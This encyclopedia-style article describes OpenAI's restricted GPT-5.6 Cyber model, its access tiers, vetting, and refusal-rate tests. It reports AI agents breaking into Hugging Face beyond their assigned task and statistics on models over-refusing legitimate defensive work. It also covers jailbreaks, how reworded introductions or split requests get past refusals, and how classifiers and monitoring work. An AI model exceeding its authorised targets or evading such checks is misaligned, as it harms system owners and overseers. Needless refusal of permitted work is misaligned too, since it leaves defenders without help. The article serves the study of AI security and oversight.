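# GPT-5.6 Cyber, OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity model of August 2026

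## What GPT-5.6 Cyber is and where it came from

GPT-5.6 Cyber is a large language model for cybersecurity. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released it on 10 August 2026. Only individuals and organisations that OpenAI has approved for advanced security testing can use it, through Daybreak Red, the upper of two access tiers in the company's Daybreak cybersecurity programme. Researchers use the model to search software for flaws and to write programs that show what an attacker could do with those flaws.

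OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Cyber by further training GPT-5.6 Sol, its general flagship of summer 2026. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two aims for this training. OpenAI wanted the model to be better at particular jobs, such as finding unreported flaws and combining several flaws into a single working attack. It also wanted the model to refuse less often when a request could serve an attacker as well as a defender.

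That second aim is why OpenAI needed a separate model. Two things can block a security researcher's requests to an ordinary OpenAI model. Filters around the model block some requests about cybersecurity, though OpenAI can lift them for a user it trusts. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse certain requests, and lifting the filters does not undo that training. OpenAI found that even without the filters, GPT-5.6 Sol still refused some of what professional testers do, such as trying to break into systems in live use. Removing those refusals took more training. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Cyber answered 95% of a set of advanced requests that Sol almost always declined.

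### Flaws, exploits and dual-use requests

An online shop's software might give every order its own page without checking whether the person opening the page placed the order. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. A program that copies names and addresses from strangers' order pages is an exploit. While the software's maker does not know about the flaw, it is a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it and the shop has no patch (a corrected version) to install.

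Serious attacks often need more than one flaw. If one of the copied addresses belongs to an employee, and a second flaw lets anyone who knows that address reset the employee's password, an attacker can combine the two flaws to get into the shop's accounts, which neither flaw would allow alone. Security researchers call such a sequence an exploit chain.

Defenders write exploits partly because a report of a flaw may be wrong. Another part of the shop's software might turn strangers away before they reach an order page, in which case the missing check does no harm. A small exploit that fetches one test order shows whether the flaw is real, and it also shows the shop's owner how bad the leak is. After the repair, the programmer runs the exploit again, and if it still works, the patch has failed. An exploit written for this kind of demonstration is called a proof of concept. Shao (2026) writes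 in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that researchers may try breaking into servers to see what an attacker could do with a flaw.

Proof that a flaw is real matters more now that AI models report flaws in bulk. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes volunteer maintainers sifting through thousands of reports, many of them false alarms. It cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects. In 94% of the projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year, too few people to investigate every report.

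The shop owner's test program would also work for the thief. A request for one is therefore dual-use, and its wording may not show who is asking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to fix the code or from someone looking for a way in. A model that answers all such requests helps the intruder, but refusing them all would make it useless to the programmer. Models had been refusing defenders' requests for some time, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described high refusal rates for defenders across the leading labs' models.

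### From Trusted Access to GPT-5.5-Cyber

OpenAI's first response was Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot scheme begun on 5 February 2026 that gave people who proved their identity fewer restrictions in security work. The same day, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it then considered its most capable for cybersecurity. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and had added automated monitors for suspicious activity. It admitted that these measures might also hinder honest developers. Teams that needed a still more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

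The first model built for such users was GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI released on 14 April to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It refused less often than the general model, GPT-5.4, and had one new skill, which OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) calls binary reverse engineering. Programmers write software as source code, which a tool translates into machine instructions, and many companies hand over only the translated version. GPT-5.4-Cyber could examine that version for flaws or hidden malicious behaviour, which helps people assess another firm's program without its source code.

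GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in two steps. The first was a limited preview, which OpenAI gave to defenders of critical infrastructure on 7 May. OpenAI trained the preview mainly to refuse less, and warned users in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) not to expect it to outperform GPT-5.5 on every security test.

OpenAI illustrated the difference with a published flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites:

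- The ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write an exploit for the flaw, and offered instead to help find out which systems had it.
- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit, along with a deliberately vulnerable practice server to try it on. It would not turn the exploit on a live server at a named address.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to the live test and wrote a program for carrying it out. It tried the program only on the local practice server, where it broke in and brought back a line of system information as proof.

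OpenAI chose the example, so it shows the limits the company intended, not how often the models stayed within them. It also shows what kind of work the cyber models are for. Most defensive tasks stop at the second step, but penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, have to take the third.

Four days after the preview, on 11 May, OpenAI announced Daybreak. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* presented it as a reply to a rival's model and reported its premise that developers should build security into software from the start instead of only hunting for flaws afterwards. Daybreak kept Trusted Access and combined it with OpenAI's models, its partner firms and Codex Security, a tool that scans code for flaws and proposes repairs. GPT-6 Cyber came out in November 2026, half a year after Daybreak began, so it is a mistake to date Daybreak's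 start to that month.

The full GPT-5.5-Cyber replaced the preview on 22 June. This time OpenAI had trained for ability as well as permissiveness, so that the model could work through a large body of code, check whether an attacker could reach a suspected flaw, and then write and test a patch. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The gain is modest, but OpenAI had not promised any gain with the preview. Later coverage tends to count only the full version. The Hacker News (2026) dates GPT-5.5-Cyber to June, and Shao lists OpenAI's earlier cyber models of the year as those of April, June and August.

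On the same day, OpenAI opened a partner programme and displayed the logos of 28 firms, including Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and IBM. Partners could add GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access to their own security products, which gave their customers the model's help without direct access to it. OpenAI recommended this model for most defensive work. The programme did not give partners GPT-5.5-Cyber, which stayed with a smaller group of verified defenders.

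By then OpenAI was also arguing that repairing flaws had replaced finding them as the slow part of defenders' work. It started Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits, in which paid experts check both the flaws and the proposed repairs before anything reaches a project's maintainers. More than 30 open-source projects signed up. According to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release*, a first sprint of five days turned up hundreds of issues and got dozens of patches accepted. The gap between issues found and patches accepted lends some support to OpenAI's argument.

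### GPT-5.6 Sol and the August release

GPT-5.6 Cyber is built on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three general models that OpenAI previewed on 26 June. The other two were the mid-range Terra and the cheaper, faster Luna. At the preview, OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for Sol and $30 per million output tokens. Although Sol is a general model, OpenAI called it the company's most capable yet for cybersecurity, and better at helping defenders find and fix flaws than at carrying out an attack from start to finish (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*).

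OpenAI kept the preview small at the US government's request. It briefed officials beforehand and admitted only partners whose names it had shared with them. The company accepted this as the quickest route to a wider release, but it objected to the arrangement becoming normal, arguing that it kept the best tools from defenders and businesses that needed them. Sol reached the public in July with the strongest safeguards OpenAI had yet used, including trained refusals and filters that could pause an answer while it was being written. According to Mascellino, OpenAI's automated search for ways around these safeguards used more than 700,000 GPU hours.

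By midsummer OpenAI had a general model that was very good at security work but had strong safeguards against it. GPT-5.6 Cyber was the version for people whose work those safeguards obstructed. OpenAI broadly repeated what it had done in June with GPT-5.5-Cyber, training for skill and fewer refusals together, but on a stronger base. It was also responding to researchers who had complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing them, even though it was supposed to be permissive. OpenAI was more cautious about skill, and said only that the new model improved on Sol at certain specialised tasks. For most defenders it still recommended Sol with the filters off, which the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, provides.

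Days before releasing GPT-5.6 Cyber, OpenAI said it was delaying its next general model, Astra, because safety testing had shown hacking abilities at the level the company calls critical. Axios discussed the two announcements together and described GPT-5.6 Cyber as part of an effort to prepare companies for attacks that AI systems carry out by themselves.

In February, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model rated High for cybersecurity, six months before GPT-5.6 Cyber, which has wrongly been called the first. High is the lower of two thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the rating at the time in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 the same rating, and Sol already had it before any further training. GPT-5.6 Cyber was the first model at that level to refuse so few requests.

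### GPT-6 Cyber

GPT-5.6 Cyber was OpenAI's newest cyber model for less than three months. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that it was the first model OpenAI had placed at Critical, the higher threshold. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it built on Astra and also rated Critical.

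The main change in GPT-6 Cyber was to how the model behaves. In July, AI agents running in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while pursuing a task that OpenAI had set them. OpenAI said in August that GPT-5.6 Cyber had played no part in the break-in, but it showed that any such model may get into the wrong systems. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets that a researcher has authorised, and wrote a new safety test that draws on the incident. The subtitle of OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* gives this limit the same weight as finding flaws, stating that the model should do its work "while staying within the scope that researchers set".

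It is harder to say how much more capable the successor is. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and to write working exploits for 948 in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs many servers. Shao notes that the Linux figure is more than five times that of a July study, but that study used GPT-5.6 Sol rather than GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks. Irregular, an outside laboratory that tested both, found them broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber did better.

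OpenAI kept offering GPT-5.6 Cyber after it released GPT-6 Cyber. It first gave the new model to a select group of Daybreak Red customers and promised it to the rest over the following weeks. At the same time, Riley reported, OpenAI began opening GPT-5.6 Cyber to every customer in the tier, which suggests that some of them had gone without it since August.

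## Who could use it, for what, and why access was restricted

Joining Daybreak is not enough to get access to GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI created the programme's two tiers when it released the model in August 2026. It did not automatically move up customers on the three earlier access levels, which CyberScoop described in May. OpenAI told these customers on a help page of 20 August that they needed separate approval for Daybreak Red, even if they already used GPT-5.5-Cyber.

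| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Models in August 2026 | General models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | Models trained for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Added by late November | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Cyber, with separate approval, and general models such as Astra with fewer refusals |
| Safeguards | Looser filters, but the models keep their trained refusals | Looser filters, and the cyber models also have fewer trained refusals |
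| Intended work | Reviewing code, sorting reports of flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | Penetration testing, simulated attacks, writing and checking exploits, controlled research into new flaws |
| Who should apply | Most defenders, as individuals or organisations | Organisations whose authorised work includes advanced testing or research |

In August, OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals as well as organisations. By late November, it was accepting individual applications only for Blue, though it said some individuals might have access to Red as an exception.

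Blue is also less open than OpenAI first made it sound. OpenAI announced in August that Blue removes the filters around the general models, but wrote in November that most safeguards still apply. The difference may be mostly in wording, because OpenAI had already warned approved users on 20 August that its systems might block a request, slow it down or pass it to another model. That warning also covers Red. Either GPT-5.6 Cyber or the system around it can still stop a user's request.

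### How OpenAI vets its users

A company applies by describing its security capabilities, its planned work and the OpenAI account it will use. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an outside service called Persona then checks the business, and OpenAI decides whether the company is suitable and for which tier.

After approval, every Daybreak setting stays off until an administrator turns it on for chosen employees or for a chosen API project (an API lets a company's own programs send requests to the model). For Red, the company must also use single sign-on, which means that staff log in through their employer's account system and the employer can shut out someone who leaves.

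OpenAI judges applicants on both their honesty and how much they could strengthen security for others. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's policy plan from April 2026, gives priority to companies whose work can protect thousands or millions of users. This favours large suppliers over researchers working alone. Buying a contract does not guarantee entry, and OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

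In its August post, OpenAI named five general controls on access and added a rule about hardware keys for individual accounts. Each makes some kinds of misuse harder and leaves others possible:

| Control | Risk it addresses | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | Strangers applying under false names | A real, verified person who means harm |
| Account security | Thieves who guess or buy a password | Malware on a computer where the user has already logged in |
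| Hardware keys, for individual accounts | Fake login pages that collect passwords and codes | A dishonest owner of the key |
| Monitoring | Misuse that looks unusual | Misuse that looks like ordinary testing, or that ends before anyone reacts |
| Approved-use restrictions | Honest users drifting beyond the agreed work | Users who lie about their targets |
| Legal attestations | Users who fear legal trouble or the loss of their access | Attackers whom no court can reach |

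Hardware keys are a strong defence against account theft, because a thief who has copied a password still lacks the physical key. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September for individual users to adopt one, then gave existing users until 1 October. But the rule hardly affects GPT-5.6 Cyber, since individuals cannot normally get Red. The security of a company's account depends on the company's own login system.

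Companies also have to protect their API keys, the secret codes their programs send with each request, because anyone who copies a key can pose as the company. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts API requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered. OpenAI's onboarding guide sets no such default for GPT-5.6 Cyber, so a stolen key for the older model may be more useful to a thief.

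Identity checks can also fail. In August, OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew Blue access from those affected and invited them to reapply. This suggests OpenAI had given some people access without checking them properly. It did not say how many there were or whether any had misused their access.

A dishonest employee of an approved company is harder to stop than a thief, because the employee logs in normally and can describe a stranger's server as an authorised target. OpenAI has no easy way to check whether the server's owner agreed. Monitoring may catch the employee, but a request for an exploit can look much the same whoever sends it. The employer has a better chance of noticing, because it knows which systems its staff are supposed to test. OpenAI advises companies to name both a reviewer and the person running the work before the first job begins.

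### What it may and may not do

Red is meant for attacks that defenders carry out on purpose, such as penetration testing and "red teaming", in which a team acts as an intruder to see whether a company's staff notice. On Amazon's cloud service, the supported uses are finding vulnerabilities, reproducing exploits and developing ways to limit the damage.

Whether a use remains forbidden depends mainly on permission. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy prohibits compromising a system with malicious intent, "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". A tester may therefore use an exploit against their company's own practice server but not against a stranger's. If a client has agreed only to a test of its website, the tester may not go on to its payroll system.

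OpenAI also forbids customers from reselling their access, sharing it with outsiders or putting the model behind a product that their own customers use. The onboarding guide limits ordinary access to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services". So a firm that sells penetration tests apparently has to join OpenAI's partner programme before it can use the model for clients, even though a client's permission makes the target legitimate.

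OpenAI's advice on running the model deals with another danger, which is that the model may do something its user never wanted, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI recommends three precautions:

- Users should run the model in an isolated environment that cannot reach sensitive production systems or the open internet. They should also test regularly whether the isolation holds.
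- They should specify which systems and actions they have authorised, and use permission settings to enforce those limits.
- Those who run the model through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, should switch from full access to auto-review. Codex then checks any action that needs extra permissions before carrying it out, and can block one that seems likely to be destructive.

OpenAI "strongly" encourages auto-review and has changed settings in its apps to steer people towards it, but the August post does not require it. The advice on isolation is also hard to follow when testing live systems, one of the jobs OpenAI built the model for, because the tester has to connect to them. The other two precautions therefore matter more for this work, as does whether the model stays within its limits, which it did not always do in a later OpenAI test.

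### Where customers could get it

Approved customers could use GPT-5.6 Cyber through OpenAI's API and Codex. On 11 August, the day after the release, OpenAI announced in *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) that both tiers were coming to Amazon Bedrock. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out AI models through Bedrock, which lets companies use them within the cloud systems they already run. AWS's *Daybreak Red* gives 12 August as the launch date. AWS customers still need OpenAI's approval and must then ask AWS for access.

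On Bedrock, the model has a context window of 272,000 tokens, so it can take in roughly 200,000 English words at once. That is enough for a fair-sized program, but the model has to work through something as large as an operating system in pieces. AWS initially offered the model only from its Ohio region.

AWS charges $13.75 per million input tokens and $82.50 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Both prices are 2.75 times what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol at its June preview, although this compares two companies' services. The gap may be larger for a whole job, because OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Cyber tends to reason at greater length than Sol and so uses more tokens.

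Partner companies have an exception to the rule on internal use. The June partner programme excluded GPT-5.5-Cyber, but OpenAI widened the programme in August. Axios named Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that could now put Daybreak's models into security products and use them in work for customers.

OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two forms of partnership. A partner can build the model into a product that does a limited job and shows customers selected results, or it can offer a managed service, in which its trained staff operate the model and the customer receives only the outcome.

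By December OpenAI was describing the work of 16 partner firms. Cisco was trying out both Blue and Red in tools that inspect add-ons for AI agents. CrowdStrike was using "GPT cyber models" to assess risks in customers' cloud systems, and Palo Alto Networks was using Daybreak to test whether an attacker could really follow a suspected route into a network. OpenAI uses the phrase "GPT cyber models" for 11 of the 16 firms without giving a version. The specialised models have reached partners' products, but it is uncertain how many of those products run on GPT-5.6 Cyber.

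The rules were tighter in August, when OpenAI told customers who could not see the Red tier to check that they had both approval for the tier and an entitlement to the specific model. At the end of November, OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Cyber as available to every organisation in Red, while GPT-6 Cyber needed further approval.

OpenAI will remove the older GPT-5.5-Cyber from the API on 1 February 2027 and has told that model's users to move to the most capable cyber model available to them. For Red organisations without approval for GPT-6 Cyber, this means GPT-5.6 Cyber.

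### The argument for a head start

OpenAI justifies releasing such a model by predicting that attackers will use AI for faster and larger attacks, some of them without human direction. In its August post, the company says that defenders have "a narrowing window to prepare", and that trusted defenders should have the best tools before attackers can use similar ones at scale.

In its April plan, OpenAI argues that no small group of American companies can keep these abilities to itself for long, because techniques spread, competitors catch up and open-source models improve. Criminals will use whatever models they can get, and even middling ones already help them. OpenAI concludes that keeping the best models from defenders would hold back defenders more than criminals. With early access, defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar models.

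OpenAI vets people more strictly as a model becomes more powerful or more permissive. It rejects unrestricted release because attackers would get the tools at once. It also rejects limiting the models to a very small group of partners, which would leave most defenders without them.

The benefit of restricting access depends a good deal on how long defenders' head start lasts. It ends when attackers can get a comparable model without passing anyone's checks, for instance by downloading an open-weight model, running it on their own computers and retraining it to refuse less. OpenAI gives no estimate of that time in the April plan or the August post. If the head start lasts only months, slow vetting uses up much of it. Nearly three months passed between the release of GPT-5.6 Cyber and when OpenAI began opening it to every Red customer. Defenders then need more time to find flaws, repair them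 and get the repairs installed, and repair was already the slow part of their work.

The claim that restrictions were holding defenders back has better support. The evidence includes the refusals that Axios reported, the complaints about GPT-5.5-Cyber, and OpenAI's own test, in which Sol completed only 2% of advanced requests even with Blue access. A tester whose requests are refused loses time or turns to a weaker model.

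Security researchers had made a similar complaint about the US government's restriction of Anthropic's model Fable 5. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*, around 100 of them signed an open letter arguing that the ban deprived defenders of the best models without removing any real risk. The government later let Anthropic restore access to another model, Mythos 5, for a vetted group of defenders.

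The letter shows that the frustration went well beyond OpenAI's customers. But its signatories were objecting to a ban, which is much blunter than vetting. Someone could agree with the letter and still think that OpenAI admits too many or too few people to Red.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want defenders to use its models. Shao reports that the company sees cybersecurity as an important way to gain more business customers, and cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. OpenAI therefore gains if customers believe that the window is closing, though this does not make the argument wrong.

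OpenAI's competitors have made similar choices. Google gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber restrictions, and in October Anthropic reorganised its own verification programme into three tiers, as Riley reported. All three companies evidently think that vetting is workable. They also compete for the same customers, so any one of them that held back alone would risk losing customers to the others.

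Some critics accept the idea of a head start but object to who gets it. O’Shei (2026) makes this point about the successor in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, and it applies equally to GPT-5.6 Cyber. He argues that large companies have the resources to go through vetting, while the independent programmers who maintain open-source software do not, and will still have to deal with the flaws that automated tools find in their code. His post is a short opinion piece without data, but the rules partly support his argument, since a volunteer who maintains a project alone cannot apply for Red.

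OpenAI has responded by subsidising access, and by October it was advertising $1 billion in Daybreak credits for defenders. Its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from nonprofits, open-source maintainers and organisations that run critical infrastructure, but promises none of them money or a particular model. The credits help with the cost but do not change the rule that keeps individuals out of Red, so a lone maintainer still depends on Blue or on help from an approved organisation.

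Relying on partners raises the opposite worry, that too many people will get access. The Next Web describes the August arrangement as "a commercial supply chain, not a research pilot". Each partner adds employees who could misuse the model and accounts that someone could steal, and OpenAI has to trust the partner to monitor both.

OpenAI replies partly that many defenders have no other way to benefit. Small hospitals, school districts and water utilities often lack the staff to run such a model, so the April plan is to reach them through security firms. OpenAI also points to the limits on what a partner's customers receive. A customer who sees a list of confirmed flaws has much less to misuse than one who can ask the model for anything. That is a fair answer about customers, but it does less to address misuse by the partner's own staff, who work with the model directly in a managed service.

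The Next Web's broader criticism is that OpenAI's bet on the window is reasonable but "unfalsifiable". Nobody can show afterwards that the company released the model at the right moment, and if it was wrong, everyone who runs the affected software bears the consequences. Although the argument as a whole is unfalsifiable, researchers can test parts of it by measuring how soon freely available models catch up with restricted ones, and how many of the flaws defenders find have been fixed by then.

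OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment", where misalignment means that the model itself acts against its user's wishes. It maintains that the benefit to defenders outweighs those risks, and that it can tighten the rules if it turns out to be wrong. In its April plan, OpenAI mentioned stricter blocking, lower usage limits and removing access where it detects abuse. Even if these measures stop further requests, users would keep any exploits they had already saved.

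## How often it answers requests that other models refuse

OpenAI limits which security requests its models answer by training the models to refuse and by putting filters around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model underneath GPT-5.6 Cyber, is a useful starting point for seeing how much each method stops.

### How GPT-5.6 Sol refuses

Sol is trained to refuse requests according to a written policy, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarises. Any user may ask for help with studying security, debugging code or searching it for flaws, as long as a person leads the search. The policy prohibits building advanced malware and releasing it indiscriminately. It also prohibits some work that professionals do, including running long automated searches for flaws and using exploit chains against other people's live systems.

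OpenAI scored how well its models follow this policy, with 1 apparently meaning no violations. On conversations from real use, Sol scored 0.981 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.928, so Sol broke the policy about a quarter as often. Because GPT-5.6 Cyber started from this stricter model, OpenAI probably had to undo more refusals in it than in GPT-5.5-Cyber.

OpenAI runs automated checks, separate from the model, on every conversation. A fast classifier first flags messages about cybersecurity or biology. For flagged messages, a second AI model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, classifies the threat an answer might pose and blocks the answer if the risk is high. With Sol, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. When these resemble patterns that precede harmful text, the system pauses the answer, and a separate check either stops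 it permanently or lets it continue.

OpenAI also watches accounts over time. If someone keeps trying to build exploit chains, it may apply stricter filters, suggest that the person apply for trusted access, or suspend the account.

The filters miss some dangerous material and also interfere with honest work. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, they caught 80.6% of the dangerous cybersecurity material. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. The company expected this to inconvenience some harmless users, and let them retry a prompt on a less capable model.

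### The completion test

OpenAI put together a set of requests and counted how often each model answered them, a measure it calls the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The requests include developing exploit chains, getting past a login without permission (authentication bypass) and gaining more control over a system than an account should have (privilege escalation).

| Model and access | Completion rate | Answered, per 1,000 requests | Unanswered, per 1,000 requests |
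|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards | 1.5% | 15 | 985 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Daybreak Blue | 2.0% | 20 | 980 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% | 573 | 427 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 95.0% | 950 | 50 |

Out of 1,000 such requests, Sol answers 15 with its safeguards on and 20 with the outer safeguards removed through Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber answers 950. On this set, almost all of Sol's refusals come from the model itself rather than the outer safeguards, so a defender gains very little by moving to Blue.

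OpenAI's published example fits this explanation. It shows the models' responses to a request for a tool to bypass an operating system's protection of stored credentials. Sol declined in nearly the same words with and without its safeguards, which suggests that the refusal came from the model rather than a filter. GPT-5.5-Cyber also declined, and only GPT-5.6 Cyber answered.

The filters might still be able to block many of the same requests, but when the model has already refused, there is no harmful answer left to block. OpenAI designed the filters to restrict ordinary users' development of exploit chains, which are one of the subjects in the test. To find out how much the filters would stop on their own, OpenAI would have to run GPT-5.6 Cyber behind Sol's full safeguards, and it reported no such result in August. Filters that remained in place in Blue may also have caused a few of the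 refusals there.

OpenAI does not say how many requests the set contains, so the small difference between Sol's two scores could be luck. If there were 200 requests, Sol answered only one more with Blue access. The gap between the two cyber models is much less likely to be luck. Even with only 100 requests, two equally willing models would almost never differ as much as 57 answers and 95.

Some press reports compared GPT-5.6 Cyber only with Sol. For instance, Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* compares the new model's 95% answer rate with Sol's 1.5%. For researchers who already had GPT-5.5-Cyber, the improvement was smaller but still large, because the share of requests left unanswered fell from 42.7% to 5%.

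The improvement matters more in a job with several steps, because refusing one step can delay everything that depends on it. If a job took five such requests, each with the same independent chance of an answer, GPT-5.5-Cyber would answer all five about 6% of the time and GPT-5.6 Cyber about 77%. Real requests are not independent, since a model that refuses one step will probably refuse similar ones.

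### What counts as an answer

OpenAI says the "completion rate" measures how often models "will respond" to the requests, but it does not say whether anyone checked the answers. A model that agreed to write an exploit and produced one that does not work might still count as having completed the request. The Next Web reads the four figures as a change in compliance, not in raw intelligence. That is the safer reading, since measuring the model's skill takes other tests.

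OpenAI also does not explain how it scored partial answers. A model might describe how a flaw works but leave out the exploit, or write an exploit for a practice server when the user asked for one that targets a live server. Either could count as an answer or a refusal.

A model that answered every request from anyone would score 100% on this test. Judging whether GPT-5.6 Cyber still refuses when it should would require a second figure for plainly criminal requests, which OpenAI did not publish with the release. OpenAI also did not describe the 5% of requests that the model left unanswered. The refusals might be sensible, or they might be ones that the training failed to remove.

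The test is also a limited guide to daily use. OpenAI ran each model at its highest publicly available level of reasoning, so users who choose a faster setting may see a different rate. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 Cyber to refuse fewer requests of this kind. The high score shows that the training worked for these requests, but the model may be less willing, or too willing, to answer other kinds.

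### Ordinary defensive work

Sol's 2.0% answer rate in Blue applies only to OpenAI's set of advanced, highly sensitive requests. OpenAI recommends Blue to most defenders, which would make no sense if Sol refused 98% of their ordinary work. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, writes that Sol can still refuse "some" highly dual-use requests in Blue. That understates the result on OpenAI's set, where Sol refused nearly all requests, but it may be accurate for defenders' work as a whole.

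OpenAI's August post gives no refusal rate for everyday work. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured one for older models. They used 2,390 requests, all of them legitimate, from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The three models tested refused 12.2% of the requests overall. The individual rates were 6.6% for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3, 10.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 19.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

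How often the models refused depended heavily on the type of work. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system, which means closing off its weak points, and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They also refused more of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" (30.5%) than of those that didn't (11.2%).

Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024 and counted vague advice as a refusal, so their 12.2% is not an estimate for Sol. The study does show how much a refusal rate depends on the choice of requests. If it had included only log analysis, it would have found no refusals from the same models.

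The study also helps explain why refusals can do more harm when an AI agent is doing the work. A student who meets a refusal can rephrase the question or do the task by hand, but an agent responding to a break-in on its own may fail at that step. Campbell and colleagues warn that it could leave the system exposed while reporting the job complete.

### Telling a tester from an impostor

In the competition, explaining that the work was legitimate seemed to make the models more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of the requests in which students mentioned that they were defenders or had permission, and 11.6% of the rest. They refused 50% of the requests that both mentioned permission and contained words such as "exploit".

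Students may have explained themselves more often when making risky requests, which would account for part of the difference. The researchers therefore removed the explanations from the refused requests and tried them again. The refusal rate for the group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, since retrying only refused requests can only lower the rate. Campbell and colleagues suggest that attackers pose as security researchers so often that models have learned to treat the claim as a trick.

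Models can also comply with requests they should refuse. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to collect stored credentials from a cloud account and delete the logs. Three leading models refused it with one introduction and complied with another, so an attacker can get help with the same actions by changing the introduction.

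Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security laboratory Irregular, argue that models should judge a request by its technical content instead of its stated purpose. Models would consider how much of an attack the answer carries out, how much harm the attack could do and how much expertise it takes. They would weigh these against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for such help. By this standard, scanning one's own code for common flaws is a minor concern, writing exploits for those flaws is more serious, and finding strangers' servers to use them on is worse still.

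This method sorts extreme cases better than those in the middle, where GPT-5.6 Cyber works. Policy writers still have to decide how to weigh a working exploit's usefulness to testers against its usefulness to thieves. Linder and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker can split a job into small requests that each look harmless.

Attackers can also use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Sol refused only 59% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests. The completion test used different requests, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But together they suggest that trained refusals are better at stopping a tester who asks plainly than an attacker who disguises the request.

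The filters matter much more against disguised requests. OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests without being rewritten. It is most concerned about these because a serious attack can take hundreds of exchanges with the model, and finding a new trick for each one would be slow and expensive. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks on CyberGym, the test of reproducing known flaws, when given the best jailbreak from the search. With blocking on, it solved 10.0% at first and none after OpenAI improved the filters.

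That result covers one attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks it received, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The institute's testers had help that an attacker would not have, including the exact wording of the policy and live feedback from the classifiers.

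With GPT-5.6 Cyber, OpenAI relies much more on account checks than on refusals. The completion test does not measure whether the model can tell an approved tester from an impostor. A thief with a stolen Red account could probably get answers about as often as the owner does, until the owner notices or OpenAI's monitoring detects the theft.

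## How well it did on OpenAI's capability benchmarks

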